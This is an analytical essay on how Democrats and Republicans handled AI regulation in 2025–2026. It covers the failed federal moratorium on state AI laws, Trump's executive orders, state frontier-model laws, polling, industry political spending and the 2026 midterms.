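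### From a ten-year ban to a 99–1 vote

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that conflicts with it. When Congress preempts state law, it usually sets a national rule, for example by requiring one safety label for a product and forbidding states to require a different one. In May 2025 House Republicans instead proposed a moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them.

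Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and the House passed it. The Senate can pass budget bills through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule restricts its use for provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget. To satisfy the rule, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal funding. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to stay eligible for additional funds from BEAD, a federal program that extends broadband. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted his version, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

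Accounts differed widely on how much funding a state would risk by not complying. The technology news site The Markup reported that the condition applied to states wanting a share of $500 million in new funding. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the text held the program's whole $42 billion "hostage".

Cantwell led the campaign against the moratorium, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* gives her account of it. On 11 June she and the committee's other Democrats demanded a markup, a session where members can debate and amend a bill. A week later she held an online discussion with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and the attorneys general of their states. Her office also published statements and letters signed by hundreds of organizations and elected officials.

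Blackburn's vote could decide the outcome. Democrats and their allies had 47 senators, and Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counts four Republicans who had openly opposed the moratorium since the Senate took it up. Together they had 51 votes, exactly enough to strike it. If Blackburn changed sides, the vote would be tied at 50 to 50, and the amendment would fail unless the vice president voted for it.

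Blackburn changed sides on the last weekend of June. She and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt some state laws, including those on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. Cantwell called the compromise "just another giveaway to tech companies" and "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the federal law that shields online platforms from much liability for what their users post. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the wording. The ban covered state laws that burden the use of AI, and the center expected so many lawsuits over what that meant that the country would end up with another kind of patchwork.

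Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate. She listed online privacy and AI bills that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had acted instead. On 30 June Cantwell and Ed Markey had introduced an amendment to remove the moratorium. Cantwell now offered it again with Blackburn, Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July, with Cruz voting to remove his own proposal and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against.

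The vote shows almost nothing about how the parties differed, since 52 of the 53 Republican senators voted with every Democrat. Once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, the moratorium was probably lost, and senators had little to gain from defending it. Outside the Senate, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had also opposed it. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrated its defeat with "This is how you take on big tech!" The conservative Heritage Foundation was also against the moratorium, although one of its policy analysts had welcomed the end of Biden's "dangerous framework" in the Washington Examiner's *Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order* (2025).

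The House votes are also a poor test of Democrats' views on the moratorium, because members were voting on a whole budget. On 3 July, every House Democrat voted against the final bill, which no longer included the moratorium.

The weeks before the Senate vote show the difference between the parties in Congress more clearly. Republicans proposed the moratorium, rewrote it twice and argued about it among themselves, while Democrats opposed each version. The Markup credits the defeat to a handful of Republican rebels and "united opposition from Democrats". Democrats wanted states to remain free to regulate AI, which did not require them to agree on what the states should do. The difference between the parties in 2025 was therefore narrower than a split between one that wanted regulation and one that wanted none.

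### Trump's order against state AI laws

Supporters of preemption kept trying to pass it. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in July that "we're still gonna work it". The next chance was the annual defense act, but the text released in December left preemption out. Trump then announced that he would act without Congress, by executive order. In *Senator Markey Statement on Trump Announcing Executive Order* (2025), Markey said that the big technology companies had turned to a politician who was "open for business" after failing with Congress again.

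Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025) on 11 December. It does not itself cancel any state law. Instead, Trump ordered officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some of their remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
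- Other agencies were to see whether they could withhold grants from states that passed or enforced such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

The last item is odd because Trump had ended the federal reporting rule for frontier models in January. Eleven months later, he was asking a different agency to consider a new one that, unlike the first, could override state laws written in the meantime.

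He also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress. The draft was not to override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the draft law, not to the task force or the funding conditions, and none of them covers state laws on catastrophic risks. In Power 107's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump’s EO punishing state AI guardrails*, Sacks presents the order as modest, calling it "a statement of principles and a set of tools" and saying the administration would not challenge every state law.

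### The argument over a patchwork of laws

Without preemption, a company that sells one AI product across the country may have to comply with 50 sets of rules, and start-ups can least afford the lawyers. Trump argued this in the order and added that some states were forcing ideology on developers, citing Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". He also wrote that the United States was in a race "with adversaries for supremacy" in AI, which in this debate chiefly meant China. The trade association TechNet had argued in the summer that a pause on state AI laws would help Congress work out a national framework with the industry.

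Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, conceded part of this. In remarks published by the committee's Democrats after Trump's order, she said she was "not here to defend every state AI law" and noted that California's governor had vetoed some bills with the support of the state's members of Congress. She opposed overriding the states "while we twiddle our thumbs here in Congress". On the day of the order, in *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025), she had invited Trump to work with both parties on a federal standard. After the July vote, Cantwell had also said she wanted a national framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers".

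Both sides said they favored national rules, but they disagreed about what should happen until Congress wrote some. The Democrats had the better argument on this point. Congress had passed very little on AI, so a ten-year pause on state laws could easily have meant ten years with hardly any rules, and it would have removed the industry's main reason to want a federal law. The Democrats' answer on China was weaker, because Cantwell asserted, without showing, that protecting people and staying ahead were compatible.

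The argument against a patchwork of state laws is strongest for frontier models, because a developer can't sensibly train a different model for each state. But Biden had set a single national rule for these models, and Trump had revoked it.

### The reasons Democrats gave

Democrats opposed preemption for several reasons, and their statements from June to December contain examples of nearly all of them:

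- On child safety, Cantwell said the Blackburn–Cruz compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", despite its exemptions.
- On deepfakes and fraud, she said after the vote that states "can fight robocalls, deepfakes and provide safe autonomous vehicle laws".
- On civil rights, she warned that the compromise could affect existing and proposed state protections.
- On state authority, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who led the AI task force of the centrist New Democrats, said Trump's order "tramples over states' rights" in *New Dem AI Task Force Chair Slams Trump Administration’s Unconstitutional Executive Order* (2025).
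- On corporate power, Markey said Trump was delivering "exactly what his billionaire benefactors demanded" in *Senator Markey Statement on Trump AI Regulation Moratorium Executive Order* (2025).
- On catastrophic risk, the nearest example comes from a state legislator. Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator in New York, had sponsored a bill on frontier models called the RAISE Act. In *Trump’s Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk* (2025) he said Republicans had no plan for "a national AI safety standard" and were putting "our safety and our future at risk".

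In June, Democrats argued mainly for consumer protection, usually citing children and deepfakes as examples. In December, their main objection was legal. Of seven Democrats in Congress who criticized Trump's order within about a day, five called it illegal or unconstitutional: Foushee, Lofgren, Klobuchar, Doris Matsui and Ted Lieu. Markey called it an "illegal power grab" the following week. In both months, Democrats also accused Republicans of serving technology companies.

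Some of the legal objections were stronger than others. Lieu, a California Democrat, argued in *REP LIEU Statement on Trump’s Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI* (2025) that an executive order "cannot create law and cannot preempt state authority". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said much the same. They were right that a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, but Trump was mostly threatening lawsuits and the loss of money, and states might give in without a court ruling. Matsui, also a California Democrat, came closer to the real dispute in *Matsui Statement on Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), which accused Trump of trying to "hold hostage the broadband funding Congress specifically authorized". Courts can rule on whether a president may add new conditions to money that Congress has already approved.

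Democrats said almost nothing about catastrophic risk in these responses. Neither Cantwell's release on the Senate vote nor Markey's statement on Trump's order mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. Beyer came a little closer when he defended the states' "responsible safety reforms" in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump’s AI Order* (2025), but that phrase could cover almost any AI law.

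Tactics partly explain the silence. Cantwell needed Republican votes, and Blackburn cared about children's safety and privacy. States' rights and hostility to big technology companies also appealed to Republicans who would not have signed a statement about extinction. Even so, Democrats passed over a strong argument against the moratorium. After January 2025, the states were the most likely source of binding rules for frontier developers, so anyone worried about catastrophic risks had an unusually good reason to oppose it.

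The reason Democrats relied on most in December was state authority, which is the least informative about their views on AI because a member of Congress can believe that states should decide whether to regulate it without wanting them to do so.

Democrats followed their statements with bills. On 17 December Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act, which would bar the administration from spending federal money to carry out Trump's order. Nine Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent, co-sponsored it. Markey also filed it as an amendment to a package of spending bills, which would be harder for Congress to ignore than a standalone bill. Beyer and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii were working separately to block the order, and Beyer later joined Matsui, Lieu and others in introducing the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal it. According to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order*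 (2025), the efforts under way in December were unlikely to win Republican support, although many Republicans in Congress agreed that states should be able to regulate AI while there was no federal standard.

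## How far Democrats became the party of AI regulation

Democrats' defense of state AI laws in 2025 made it easy to call them the party of AI regulation. That label combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: Democrats propose and pass more AI regulation than Republicans do, voters expect them to, and companies and campaigns act as if Democrats do.

### State laws on frontier models

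The evidence that Democrats regulate more is best in the states, where Democratic governors signed the three best-known laws on frontier models:

- Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework showing how they apply safety standards, and whistleblowers get legal protection. Companies and the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025).
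- Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. From January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

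These laws deal mainly with catastrophic risks. Biden's order made companies report to the government, whereas the states make them publish their safety plans. Companies still largely decide how safe a model has to be. Newsom said he signed SB 53 because California could protect people while its AI industry thrived. MLex's *California AI safety law targeting large tech companies enacted by governor* (2025) also quotes him on "pressing the federal government to act on national standards".

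Republican states regulate AI too. Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) found that states led by either party were developing laws against consumer harms. Texas's Republican governor signed a broad AI law a month later.

### Democrats against SB 1047

Exactly a year before he signed SB 53, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. The Assembly, where Democrats held about three quarters of the seats, had passed it by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

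In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he thought a law covering only the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

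The first objection is a fair criticism of any threshold based on cost or computing power, but it is a reason to cover more models, and SB 53 also singles out large developers and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The second objection fits a lending algorithm better than a frontier model. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if most people use it for harmless tasks.

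The bigger difference between the two bills was how much they required of companies. When Newsom vetoed the first bill, he announced a working group. Its report recommended the transparency rules and whistleblower protections that became the core of SB 53. KQED covered the signing under the headline *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). After the veto she thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). KQED thought politicians like Pelosi were nervous about opposing the big technology companies. Her stated concern for small entrepreneurs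 and academics applies only indirectly, because very few small companies could spend $100 million on training a model. But start-ups and academics often build on models that large companies release openly, and those companies might have released fewer under SB 1047.

Eight California Democrats in the US House, including Zoe Lofgren, also asked Newsom for a veto, according to CCIA (2024), a technology trade group. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren and Anna Eshoo welcomed late amendments to the bill but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design. Lofgren wanted federal rules that were "based on empirical data and fit for purpose". "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance," she said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Relying on Washington turned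 out badly, since Trump revoked Biden's order less than four months later. Lofgren's opposition to preemption in 2025 was still consistent with her earlier position, since she had wanted federal rules to replace state ones.

Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, went further and backed the federal moratorium in May 2025. In 2024 he had signed a state law against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring and housing, while warning against complex rules and urging a federal solution, as the Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* describes. His spokeswoman said in KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025) that he favored preempting state law for several years, ideally fewer than ten, "to give Congress time to figure this out".

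Every Democratic senator then voted to remove the moratorium, but Polis still backed a federal framework in December, while hoping that Colorado could improve its own law, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). In Route Fifty's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations* (2026), he defended his vetoes of other bills by calling technology "a very important sector for growth". Colorado's Democratic senator Michael Bennet, by contrast, opposed Trump's order against state AI laws. In his office's *Bennet Statement on President Trump's Executive Order Blocking State-Level AI Laws* (2025), he called it a "dangerous overreach of power" that weakened Colorado's ability to protect children and consumers.

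Democrats govern California and Colorado, so they tend to be the ones who both write and stop AI laws there. This makes a count of laws by party a little misleading. A Democratic governor vetoed California's SB 1047, but a Republican governor would probably have vetoed it too.

### Bills in Congress with a sponsor from each party

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote some of the strictest federal proposals together. Their September 2023 framework would require companies to get a license from an independent body to develop the most capable general-purpose models. That body could audit the companies, people harmed by AI could sue them, and they could not claim Section 230 immunity.

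On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10^26 operations for dangers such as humans losing control of them or adversaries using them as weapons. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if it did. The department would also have to draft a plan for permanent federal oversight. Congress has not passed the bill.

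In the summer of 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set safety and transparency requirements for frontier developers. The bill would also preempt some state law. Trahan, a leading Democrat on AI, had thus accepted in principle some preemption in exchange for federal rules. Her party had refused preemption when Republicans offered no federal rules in return.

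These bills are evidence that support for AI regulation crosses party lines, at least on catastrophic risks. Hawley was more willing than Newsom or Pelosi to stop a company from releasing a model. The parties are further apart on present harms. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require developers to evaluate certain systems for discrimination before deployment, is a Democratic bill. The description "party of AI regulation" therefore fits Democrats better on bias than on bioweapons, which one would not guess from the state laws.

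Still, Hawley's sponsorship is weak evidence of how other Republicans would vote. Their leaders in Congress spent 2025 trying to preempt state AI laws. It seems fair to say that Democrats as a party were more open to regulation, though the members of Congress who wanted the most regulation came from both parties.

### Trump's order of June 2026

The Trump administration also took some steps toward overseeing frontier models. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials were to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government up to 30 days to examine such a model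 before releasing it to other trusted partners.

Participation is voluntary. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts this with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and stresses that the order authorizes no mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service points out that a major developer could decline to take part. It also sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting against cyberattacks.

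But the administration soon went beyond voluntary cooperation. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. Biden's reporting rule did not give officials the power to force a withdrawal. In October a new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

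By 2026, Republicans in the White House had accepted that the government should examine powerful models and sometimes intervene. The remaining disagreement was mostly over whether to set the rules in law. Democrats wanted duties that applied to every large developer and that courts could enforce, whereas Trump preferred requests and case-by-case pressure. The difference matters to companies because a statute is easier to plan for than an official's next decision.

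### Which party voters trust

The public trusted Democrats to handle AI about as much as it trusted Republicans. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 about which party would do a better job of handling AI. The Democratic Party got 23 percent and the Republican Party 21 percent, while 39 percent trusted neither and nearly two in ten trusted both equally (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

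A two-point lead is too small to be meaningful in a poll of this size. The answers from each party's own supporters are stronger evidence against calling Democrats the party of AI regulation. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of Democrats thought their party was better on AI, and about the same share of Republicans preferred theirs. Roughly three in ten in each party trusted neither. Although 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, Democrats had not gained much from it.

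Majorities in both parties want AI regulation. In spring 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed AI development, or to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans chose to keep the rules. In the 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

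The parties differed more over speed. In the same poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats more about the environment. These answers suggest that Democratic politicians have somewhat more room to regulate without upsetting their own voters, but they don't show that voters expect regulation from them.

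### What companies and campaigns did

Leading the Future, the AI industry's best-known political group, did not simply fund Republicans, which suggests that AI companies did not see Democrats as the party of regulation. The group is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the major Democratic donor Ron Conway.

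By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million. It spent $8.2 million of this opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Donors who wanted regulation also spent money on Democratic races. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave $3 million in October to a group supporting Wiener, who was running for Pelosi's seat.

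Both sides were thus spending money to influence which kind of Democrat would win, which makes sense only if they thought the party's position was still open. Hashim and Irwin expect the industry's plan for 2028 to be "much more partisan", so donors may be starting to treat the Democrats as the party of AI regulation.

Democratic campaigns had fewer doubts about raising the issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) reports that in almost half of the key House races, the party's campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in the public notes it posts to guide outside groups' advertising. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' ad spending. *A generative election* (Merchant 2026) quotes a count of more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats ran ads against technology companies or data centers.

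Democratic ads usually targeted the cost of data centers and the tax breaks for building them. One unusual ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Republicans campaigned on the issue too. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their ties to data centers, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

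### The 2026 midterms and the bills for 2027

Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, flipping at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan took the result as a mandate to regulate AI, calling it "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won". She cited exit polls in which voters called AI and data centers a major factor, and more than 40 local ballot measures on data centers, all but one of which went against unchecked building.

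They did win, but so did Democrats of almost every other kind. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI policy publication Transformer, thought AI had not decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though he still considers strong AI legislation much more likely (Hashim (2026), *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Before the election, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue, and 3 percent in a Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI the country's most important problem. Trahan's exit polls asked about major factors, which is a lower bar because a voter can have several. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* gives AI anxiety part of the credit for the Democratic wins, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

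The ballot measures are a poor guide to views on catastrophic risk, because someone can vote against a data center over electricity bills and have no opinion on whether AI developers should test their models for bioweapons risks.

Democrats' plans for January 2027 contain the same mixture. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), they intend to protect consumers from data centers' energy costs, require independent testing of advanced models and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Schumer, who had asked experts for their p(doom) in 2023, named energy costs among his priorities. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent AI agency and called for a ban on superintelligent AI during his campaign.

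Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and make developers report near misses. The government could order a company to fix or pause a model if the company failed to control a catastrophic risk. She once thought the original bill was the most a Republican Congress would allow, but now calls such requirements "table stakes".

Trump could veto any of this, and he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Hashim estimated early on that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. They would then need four Republican senators to get most bills through the Senate. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and 29 House Republicans. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill after such an election defeat. If he didn't, Democrats could attach rules to must-pass legislation, a tactic both parties have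 tried.

Democrats would have to agree among themselves before they could become the party of AI regulation. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, describe progressives around Bernie Sanders who want moratoriums and taxes to protect workers, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions, and others who would start with disclosure rules already in force in the states. Another group has taken up the AI safety movement's demands, such as independent audits and limits on chip exports. "There is no plan," a party insider told them. "It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

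Likely presidential candidates are already using the issue, according to Mills and Curi's *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026). ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda ahead of 2028* (2026) reports one of several new efforts to give the party an AI policy.

Janet Haven of Data & Society, who took part in Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios, doubts that a majority will be enough. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (2026), she argues that both parties habitually give in to the industry's money and its warnings about growth and national security. Her examples are the hearings after the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, which led to no federal privacy law, and the Senate roadmap. The campaign against SB 1047 also fits her account, although Newsom and Lofgren raised objections that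 someone could hold without being lobbied. Trahan's bill should be a good early test of Haven's warning, because the power to pause a model is probably the first thing companies will ask Democrats to remove.
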